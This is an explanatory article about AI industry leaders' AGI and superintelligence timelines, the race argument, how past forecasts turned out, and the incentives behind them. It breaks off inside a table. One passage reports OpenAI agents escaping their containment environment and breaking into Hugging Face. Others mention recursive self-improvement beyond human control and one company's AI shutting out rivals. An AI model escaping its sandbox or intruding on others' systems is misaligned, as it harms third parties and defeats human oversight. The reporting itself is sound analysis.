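# Short AGI timelines and the race argument: what AI company leaders say, why, and with what effect

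## What do AI leaders mean by AGI, timelines and the race?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. No law or scientific body sets a definition, and the companies pursuing AGI define it differently. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. In the second half of 2026, the best-known AI industry leaders mostly gave timelines of three years or less, and two of them said that AGI, or something beyond it, had already arrived.

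People who publicly predict that AGI is near often add a second claim, that if one developer holds back, another will build AGI anyway, sooner or with less care. This second claim becomes the race argument when a developer gives it as a reason to go fast. Critics reply that both claims help AI companies raise money and escape restraint. The claims are logically independent and each needs its own evidence, since AGI could be near even if only one developer were pursuing it, or far off even if many were competing to build it.

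### Definitions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Because this definition is based on paid work, a system could meet it and still fail at things a child finds easy. R&D World (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80% and predicted a "jagged" AGI within a couple of years, meaning one with uneven abilities that could still handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Much paid work is physical, though, so the date of AGI could shift by years depending on whether jobs such as nursing and bricklaying count.

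Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he said that a system must have every cognitive ability that people have to count as AGI. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly all people, including physicists, would fail this test.

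Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, uses a much less demanding definition. Earlier in 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. By AGI he meant an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World notes that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

Suppose that at the end of 2028 AI does most of the economy's paid work better than people do, but does not learn on the job and has not produced a new theory in physics. By Huang's standard, AGI would have arrived years earlier. OpenAI could reasonably announce that it had reached AGI, and Hassabis could reasonably disagree. Whether a forecast of "AGI by 2028" was correct would therefore depend on who made it.

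Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". He means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. His shorthand is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which conveys that a great many copies could run at once. His standard is more demanding than OpenAI's in one respect, because it compares AI with the best people in a field rather than the ordinary worker.

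Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, but in 2026 people began to use the word more loosely. On 22 November Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Two days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since the 19th century. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). In late September President Trump had signed an order, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей*, telling federal agencies to say "superintelligence" in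 place of "artificial intelligence", so in official American usage the word can now cover software as simple as a spam filter.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anyone who expects this will also expect progress towards superintelligence to accelerate. The danger is that AI could then improve faster than people can control or adapt to it. In a post on 25 November 2026, reported in Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Part of the process has begun. Axios reports that in September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

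### The leaders and their current timelines

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference of Amazon's cloud business on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, and that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). That forecast included no date for AGI, but Altman has been more definite at other times. In February, he said at a summit in India that AI could reach superintelligence within two years, as NDTV reported. In late August, PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI* reported that by the end of 2026, now weeks away, OpenAI expected to have an internal system that Altman would call AGI.

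In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer", which would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Scaling laws describe how models become more capable, in a fairly predictable way, as developers train them with more computing power. Amodei notes that the evidence for them now covers more than a decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that they are only empirical trends, like Moore's law about the density of computer chips, which eventually stopped holding. Both descriptions are accurate. Amodei and Marcus disagree about how far anyone can extend a trend that nobody can derive from first principles, though the trend has so far held up better than Marcus expected.

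In August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He said the reason was that AGI was close, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. In October he told a writer profiling him that he expected AGI in two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029; earlier in the year he had thought three to five. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he thought in April that AI still lacked continuous learning from new experience, better memory, and reasoning without elementary mistakes. Among the leaders who give a date for AGI, Hassabis has both the latest date and the strictest definition, so some of the gap between his date and Altman's may come from their different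 definitions.

Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. His statements since June 2026 are hard to reconcile. In June he thought AI "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way" was probably a year or two away, NDTV reported. In July he told *The Economist* that AI would do any task better than a human within five years. On 31 August he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital, meaning anything that does not require "shaping atoms", at a superhuman level. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. In November he announced that superintelligence had arrived. Days later he used the future tense again, saying that superintelligence and robots "will" vastly outperform humans in all fields, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*. These statements are consistent only if the superintelligence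 he announced falls short of AI that beats people at everything. The forecast for the end of 2027 is the most useful, because it has a date and a fairly clear scope.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gives no date. In June, South (2026) reported in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It* that Zuckerberg had opened an earnings call by saying Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". "Personal superintelligence" is closer to a product description than a threshold of ability, and without a date or a test, nobody could show that Zuckerberg was wrong.

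Huang, finally, says AGI is already here. He declared this on X in early September, in response to the news that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model on Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such declaration of the year. About a week earlier, PCWPlus had reported his view that the debate over AGI was pointless and that useful work was what mattered. Unlike the other five leaders, he heads a company whose main business is selling them and their competitors the chips they need. Nvidia announced in November that its board had reinstated him as chief executive.

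People in this industry have long predicted that AGI was near, and many of those predictions were wrong, but the current ones start from AI that is already very capable. Amodei writes that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. It has helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused part of its development work. LeCun's point about driving still stands, and some of the gaps on Hassabis's list remain. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 is extrapolating from rapid, visible progress, but that progress may not lead where they expect.

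### Why frontier models need so much capital

The scaling laws that support short timelines also explain the expense. Each further step in capability tends to take a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so costs rise much faster than capability. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors to train GPT-6 Astra. Companies must also pay for buildings, power and cooling, and they have to commit the money before they know how good the next model will be. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). The top of that range is nearly double what it spent in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI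 race*. Running a model after training also takes computing power, which is partly why Meta has not yet launched its Muse agent worldwide. Few companies earn enough from AI to cover these costs, and the rest must persuade investors that something very valuable is coming.

### How the two claims combine

Axios describes AI leaders in late 2026 as facing a choice between slowing down, which risks falling behind, and pressing ahead, which risks losing control. How risky slowing down looks depends on the claims about short timelines and the race taken together.

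A developer with a six-month lead might consider pausing for six months to do safety work, which would let its rival catch up. If AGI is ten years away, the pause takes 5% of the remaining time, and the developer has years to regain its lead. If AGI is two years away, the pause takes 25% of the remaining time and leaves only eighteen months. The expected loss from a delay is roughly *p* × (*V* − *W*), where *p* is the probability that the delay changes who reaches AGI first, *V* is the value of the developer getting there first, and *W* is the value of the rival doing so. The claim that AGI is near implies a higher *p* if a rival is close behind, and the claim that the rival is hostile or less careful implies a lower *W*.

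Recursive self-improvement widens the gap between *V* and *W* further, because the first company to achieve it might gain a permanent lead. Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 that this was one of three possible endgames. In the first, an international body would inspect AI developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear energy. In the second, the leading laboratories would merge their efforts in a joint institution like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. In the third, a single company's self-improving AI would let it shut out everyone else, or in Altman's phrase melt their GPUs (the processors that AI runs on). He called the third "terrible" and seemed to favour the international body, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026). Even a company that doesn't want to dominate has a reason to race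 if it fears that another company will.

The formula leaves out what a delay might gain. If developers do not yet know how to control the systems they are about to build, a near date for AGI leaves them less time to learn, which makes each extra month of preparation more valuable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, drew this conclusion in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei said the same month, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that "we need to slow down". Both men hold short timelines. A short timeline raises the stakes of both hurrying and delaying, so it is not enough by itself to justify either choice.

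The second claim shifts the argument in favour of speed. If rivals will carry on regardless, a developer who pauses alone loses its place and makes the world little safer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His conclusion holds only if the rival is close enough to take the lead, would not slow down if others did, and would bring about a much worse outcome by succeeding than one's own side would. Speakers also disagree about who the rival is. Bessent means China. Zuckerberg warns of AI power concentrated in a few hands (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said he would no longer contribute to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American companies.

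## How have the leaders' forecasts turned out?

The race argument depends on a date for AGI, and company leaders have been giving dates long enough that some have passed. Their short-term forecasts about software have mostly come true, on time or some months late. Their forecasts that AI would surpass people at everything have failed or are not yet due. OpenAI's main forecast about scientific discovery was much too cautious.

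The table below lists twelve forecasts by five leaders or their companies. Seven of them appear in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly list of AI forecasts with grades for those whose deadlines have passed. "Late" means the forecast came true, or largely came true, after its deadline.

| Who, where and when | Wording | Deadline | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, post on X, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
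| Altman, blog post *Reflections*, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Right, but only just, and only in programming |
| Altman, same post | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | None | Too vague to grade |
| Hassabis, interview, January 2025 | AGI is "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, website, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due, and behind schedule |
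| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Late |
| Amodei, same event | "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Late outside Anthropic, disputed within it |
| Zuckerberg, podcast, April 2025 | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | October 2026 | Probably right |
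| Musk, talk, June 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Weeks left; Musk says it has happened |
| OpenAI, livestream, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Right, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI, same livestream | "a true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, website, November 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Too cautious |

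Musk's 2024 forecast is the clearest failure. Taylor graded it "mostly false" but added that AI's uneven abilities make such claims hard to judge. Still, AI was not close to matching a capable person in all areas. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus cites the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of tasks that people do online, of which AI could do only 2.5% in late 2025. Marcus also recalls that in 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and Musk later moved the date to 2026.

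Musk defined the AI in his 2025 forecast as "smarter than any human at anything". The superintelligence he announced in November 2026 falls short of that definition, judging by his own August forecast for the end of 2027.

Altman's claim to know how to build AGI has no date or test, so he could be right and still need twenty years to build it. His forecast about agents can be roughly checked. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 nearly everyone found AI agents too unreliable to use. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over December tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could leave whole projects to it. Agents had therefore entered one occupation, programming, just before Altman's deadline. Most of the commercial growth came afterwards, with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic growing at an annualised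 700% in the first half of 2026.

Hassabis's forecast has been fairly steady. In January 2025 he estimated that AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2030. By early 2026 his estimate had moved to 2029 to 2031, but in October it was back within the original range. His 2025 test for AGI required AI to invent important scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not have met it.

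### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether his forecast came true depends on both. A count could include all the code that AI produces, even scripts that someone runs once and throws away, or only merged code, which a team has accepted into a shared codebase.

In September 2025, when the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code and that only a minority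 of teams had reached 90%. Greenblatt based this partly on conversations with Anthropic staff. Including throwaway scripts would bring the share closer to 90%. He expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, instead of three to six.

That estimate may have been about right. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But in July Wiblin gave Anthropic's figure as 80%. AI's share is unlikely to have fallen while the models were improving, so the two figures probably count different things. If Cherny's figure is right for merged code across the company, the forecast came true about four months late, but if the 80% figure is right, it had not quite come true by the summer.

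In February 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the 90% mark had been reached "at least at some places", and called it "a very weak criterion". People had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He said there are several harder thresholds between the two, such as AI doing 90% of everything a software engineer does, including testing and setting up systems. The distinction is reasonable, since Greenblatt notes that when AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's merged code, the company's employees reported that it sped them up by only 20 to 40%. But if the criterion is that weak, meeting it is also weak evidence that AGI is close.

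Greenblatt was bothered less by Amodei's aggressive forecast than by his failure to admit plainly that it was wrong. Amodei has an incentive to make AI progress look fast, while Anthropic's approach to safety depends partly on people trusting what the company says about its models. Greenblatt also pointed out in Amodei's defense that he had said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, and that many reports dropped the "may".

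People who track such forecasts disagreed about this one. Taylor marked it "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines of code is not a relevant measure, although Amodei says he meant lines. In an online thread headed *Dario Amodei*, one commenter took him to mean economically useful code, since he had been talking about jobs. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* judged that the forecast had done badly across the industry, citing AI-written shares of code of about 25% at Google and 30% at Microsoft. But the Google figure dates from late 2024, before Amodei spoke, and the Microsoft figure from mid-2025, before either of his deadlines had passed. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) says its writer had expected to laugh at the forecast on its anniversary, but it concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in oversimplifying.

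Running scorecards can also mislead readers by linking forecasts to news that doesn't test them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links each day's AI news to the forecasts it might bear on. In November 2026 it linked Amodei's 90% forecast to a new Anthropic product whose agents review and approve code changes. The site labels these links as news, not grades, but a reader could easily take this one as support for Amodei. The product's launch in November 2026 doesn't show how much code AI was writing in September 2025.

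### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic has stated its best-known forecast with varying degrees of confidence. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. On 6 March 2025, responding to a White House request for advice on its AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's website summarised the submission in stronger terms, using "we expect" and "late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this forecast to Amodei's more cautious essay. The submission also stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

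If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2027, the website's forecast will have failed, but the essay's will not have, because "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt tried to put numbers on the wording. He read "expect" as a probability above 50%, "could" as perhaps above 25%, and the statement about the administration as something like 80% by January 2029. For the sake of argument, he settled on 50% for early 2027, though his own estimate was 6%.

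Greenblatt then turned Anthropic's description of powerful AI into three tests. AI would have to be able to do AI research with essentially no human help, do the same for the remote part of most companies' scientific research in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He counts the forecast as false if AI obviously fails these tests at the start of July 2027.

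Rather than wait until then, he worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, those 27 months of progress had to fit into 17, so he compressed the timeline to about 60% of its length. In the resulting milestones, a 2× speed-up means that AI is worth as much to the company as having its research engineers work twice as fast.

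| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of engineering task that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3× | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5× | Many months |
| December 2026 | Much higher | Nearly all research engineering |
| Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 | 1.75× | Nearly one day |

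On this path, AI would take over the rest of AI research in February 2027, and powerful AI would follow in March. Greenblatt doubted this timeline mainly because the trends were too slow. The research group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its trend pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and the tasks it uses are tidier than most real work. Greenblatt also expected the last few skills needed for full automation to be unusually hard to train.

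AI progress in the first half of 2026 was faster than Greenblatt had expected. In April, Anthropic reported that, according to a staff survey, its Claude Mythos Preview model had made employees about four times as productive. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company had not explained what it meant by this, and that the true speed-up was probably about 1.55× for technical work overall and 1.75× for research engineering. Even his lower figure almost matched the March milestone on Anthropic's path, and he had not expected that level until December.

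If staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by a smaller factor, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Greenblatt models the pace of research as (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45, so with computing power unchanged, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace would rise to ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times. He thinks the exponents are uncertain enough to change this result substantially.

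The length of tasks that AI models can complete also grew faster than Greenblatt had forecast. Wiblin reported that by early July the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test them. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside AI companies, which gives about one working day. He had expected models to reach that level in December, whereas Anthropic's path required them to complete two-week tasks by June.

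Greenblatt had been most wrong about large projects whose results are easy to check. In spring 2026, he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had given AI agents two huge software projects and an hour or two of guidance. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. An agent can write tests for such a project and correct its work until it passes them, so its mistakes rarely make the project fail. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check, but the actual factor was about twenty. On a hard problem in AI research, which depends more on good ideas, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about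 15% to a little under 30%.

Anthropic's forecast was harder to meet in the second half of the year. For the forecast to be on track, AI should by now be doing nearly all research engineering. In September, OpenAI announced an automated research intern. This resembles Greenblatt's milestone for that month, which included AI that could do a junior research engineer's job under some supervision. But OpenAI chose the label and judged the result itself, and its target for a full automated researcher is still March 2028. When OpenAI published these targets, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the dates might be quite wrong.

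Some of the abilities Anthropic described have arrived on time. Amodei's 2024 essay listed proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch among the abilities of powerful AI, and by late 2026 AI had done both. The list also included writing extremely good novels and being more skilled than the most capable people at anything they can do through a computer.

Amodei's dates have moved as well. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in roughly 20 to 24 months. In June 2026 Amodei put it one or two years away if the scaling laws held. The earliest date was now closer, but the latest was still about two years away, so it had slipped by about 15 months. He was more confident about the longer term, giving a 90% chance in February 2026 of powerful AI within ten years. He said his main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to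 Mars or writing a novel.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

The leaders have not always exaggerated. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By July 2026 one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau had put a 60% chance on an OpenAI reasoning model solving one of these problems during 2025. His forecast was about a year too early, and OpenAI's was too late by at least as much, so the company was no more accurate than an enthusiast whose forecast had looked foolish at the end of 2025. In another forecast on Taylor's list, the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models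 would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and they did at least that well on METR's software tasks.

Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, GPT-4 could answer a question about this correctly. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take a decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin was finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened just as Opus 4.5 began to shorten them again, and he calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. The *AI 2027* team already expected very fast progress, but they also moved their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's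 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo changed his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Some sceptical forecasts were right. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had chosen for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor graded this prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, which was on reading comprehension.

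### What so small a sample can show

Seven of the twelve forecasts in the first table have come due and can be graded. Three were right or probably right, two came true late, one was wrong and one was too cautious. The two late ones and two of the three successes concern code or the agents that write it. In such work, which a computer can quickly check, the leaders' dates have been right or off by months. None of their forecasts that AI would surpass people at everything has come true yet, so the table gives no basis for estimating how late the remaining ones will be.

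These forecasts are also not a fair sample of what the leaders believe. Taylor found that most of the predictions for 2025 on her list overestimated AI, but she points out that people who expect little to happen in the next year seldom make notable predictions about it. The twelve forecasts are also closely related, since the release of Opus 4.5 alone strongly affected how those about agents and code turned out.

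A single missed forecast is weak evidence. Suppose Anthropic's "expect" meant a 50% chance that powerful AI would arrive by July 2027, against Greenblatt's 6%. If it has not arrived by then, the evidence will favour Greenblatt's view by a factor of only 1.9 (94% to 50%). If it has, the evidence will favour Anthropic's view by a factor of about 8 (50% to 6%). Five independent misses of this kind would favour the sceptic by more than 20 to 1, but forecasts that all depend on the same few models and the same scaling trend are far from independent.

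## What do company leaders gain and lose by saying AGI is near?

A leader who says that AGI is near may find it easier to raise money, hire researchers and get governments to listen. The same statement can frighten customers, invite regulation and, if it appears in a document used to sell shares, expose the company to lawsuits. The balance depends on the audience and on how soon the company hopes to go public. These incentives don't show whether leaders believe their forecasts, because people can benefit from saying what they believe.

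### What a near date brings

A young AI company has few sales to show investors, so it relies on a forecast to raise money for computing power. In 2026 The Information reported that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to use AI to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650 million. Inherent, which is also pursuing recursive self-improvement, had raised $50 million.

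Anthropic fits this description less well than it once did. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, while its revenue for 2023 to 2025 totaled only $5.0 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. But most of the capital seems to have arrived after sales took off. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Six months later it had $131.7 billion, and its own business had generated only about $3.9 billion of the increase. That suggests about three-quarters of the $141.1 billion came in during those six months, when Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion. Investors were still paying mostly for future growth, since the May funding round valued the company at $965 billion, about 49 times its revenue for the twelve months to June.

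Forecasts may also help with hiring. In the prospectus for Anthropic's first public share sale, its founders present their commitment to the company's mission as an advantage in attracting talented staff, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. That mission, to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, feels more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is thirty. Hiring on these terms has a drawback, as Anthropic found when Jacob Coxon resigned in September. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that if a laboratory seeks out staff who worry about extinction, some will eventually act on that worry.

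A forecast can double as advertising to customers. When Anthropic announced that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, it presented the figure as a sign that recursive self-improvement was coming, The Information noted. Anthropic also sells Claude to programmers, who could take the same figure as a recommendation. Altman made his December prediction about OpenAI's next models at a conference for customers of Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to OpenAI's technology. It is hard to know how many sales such talk brings in. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, but a company can try a coding tool in an afternoon and hardly needs a forecast to judge it.

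Forecasts also attract press coverage. In May 2026 Anthropic showed Axios the research agenda of its Anthropic Institute before publishing it. The resulting article, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), leads with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's prediction of a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Such attention is especially useful to a company about to hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. "Retail investors will buy the story, not the model," the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said in Straight Arrow News' *Why AI CEOs are rewriting their workforce predictions ahead of IPOs*. In the same article Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University, argued that Google has less need of headlines because billions of people already use its products. If publicity were the main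 motive, Google's leaders should therefore be quieter about AGI than their rivals, but Hassabis is not. However, Alphabet also wanted investors' money in mid-2026, when it announced a sale of $80 billion in new shares.

Saying AGI is near gives officials a reason to listen. When Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, it was telling the president's staff that they, not their successors, would have to deal with it. In June 2026 it called for a pause, days after filing confidentially for its IPO. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the call as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". But rules for frontier companies would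 bind Anthropic too, so it would gain an edge only if the rules burdened its rivals more or if it had an unusual say in writing them. The timing of the call is suggestive, but it doesn't show that either condition holds.

### What a near date costs

Officials who believe AGI is near may nationalise AI companies or tax AI specifically, which they would have little reason to do if they thought AI was just another kind of software. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed possible nationalisation among its political risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) reports that the company also told investors that governments might tax AI specifically.

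Public anger could hurt a company even if its models have done nothing wrong. Anthropic warned investors that it could face lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and a damaged reputation if people merely thought its models were manipulative, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. A company that has said for years that its technology might cause a catastrophe would also struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen one. The company could not count on insurance either, since Anthropic says the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover such an event.

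A vague forecast avoids some of these drawbacks. Zuckerberg offers customers the benefit of "personal superintelligence" without saying when, or whether, it will be able to do their jobs. Other leaders had been much blunter about jobs, and in 2026 two of them changed their tone.

### The softened job forecasts

In 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. Altman had repeatedly said AI would make some jobs disappear completely, especially in fields like customer support. In May 2026, Straight Arrow News reports, Amodei told a conference in New York that he thought AI would make people more productive rather than replace them. On 26 May Altman said AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then, and around the same time he said he was "delighted to be wrong". Anthropic filed confidentially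 for its IPO on 1 June, and OpenAI soon announced that it had done the same.

Smeaton sees both the alarming predictions and the retreats from them as ways to stay in the headlines before a company goes public. Commercial motives would also explain why the forecasts became less alarming. A tool that helps workers is easier to sell than one that replaces them, both to employers who need their staff to cooperate and to small investors who have jobs themselves.

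The leaders may also have been responding to evidence. Altman was admitting that a prediction had not come true when he expected, as a careful forecaster should. Studies of AI's effect on jobs had mixed findings, and a World Economic Forum report from January 2026 concluded that the outcome would depend on how fast the technology advanced and how quickly people adapted to it. This defence is weaker for Amodei, because he was making a new prediction, and job figures from the first few years of AI agents are weak evidence of what much more capable systems will do.

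Yet that summer both men's companies still expected AGI or powerful AI within about two years. If AI will outperform people at most paid work that soon and most jobs are safe, then either employers will be slow to use it or people will find new work about as fast as AI takes over their old work. Either could happen, but in that case the leaders changed their view of the labour market and kept much the same expectations for AI.

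By October Anthropic sounded gloomier again. It told prospective shareholders that AI might cause economic disruption like that of earlier technologies, "but greater in magnitude", and promised $200 million for work with governments on the effects. The warning suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying only to soothe investors, though US securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose such risks.

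### Contracts that attach money to AGI

For years, OpenAI had a direct financial interest in whether it had reached AGI, because the rights of its main investor, Microsoft, depended on the answer. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the arrangement from Microsoft's first investment in 2019 to its apparent end.

| Date | How the companies would identify AGI | What depended on it |
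|---|---|---|
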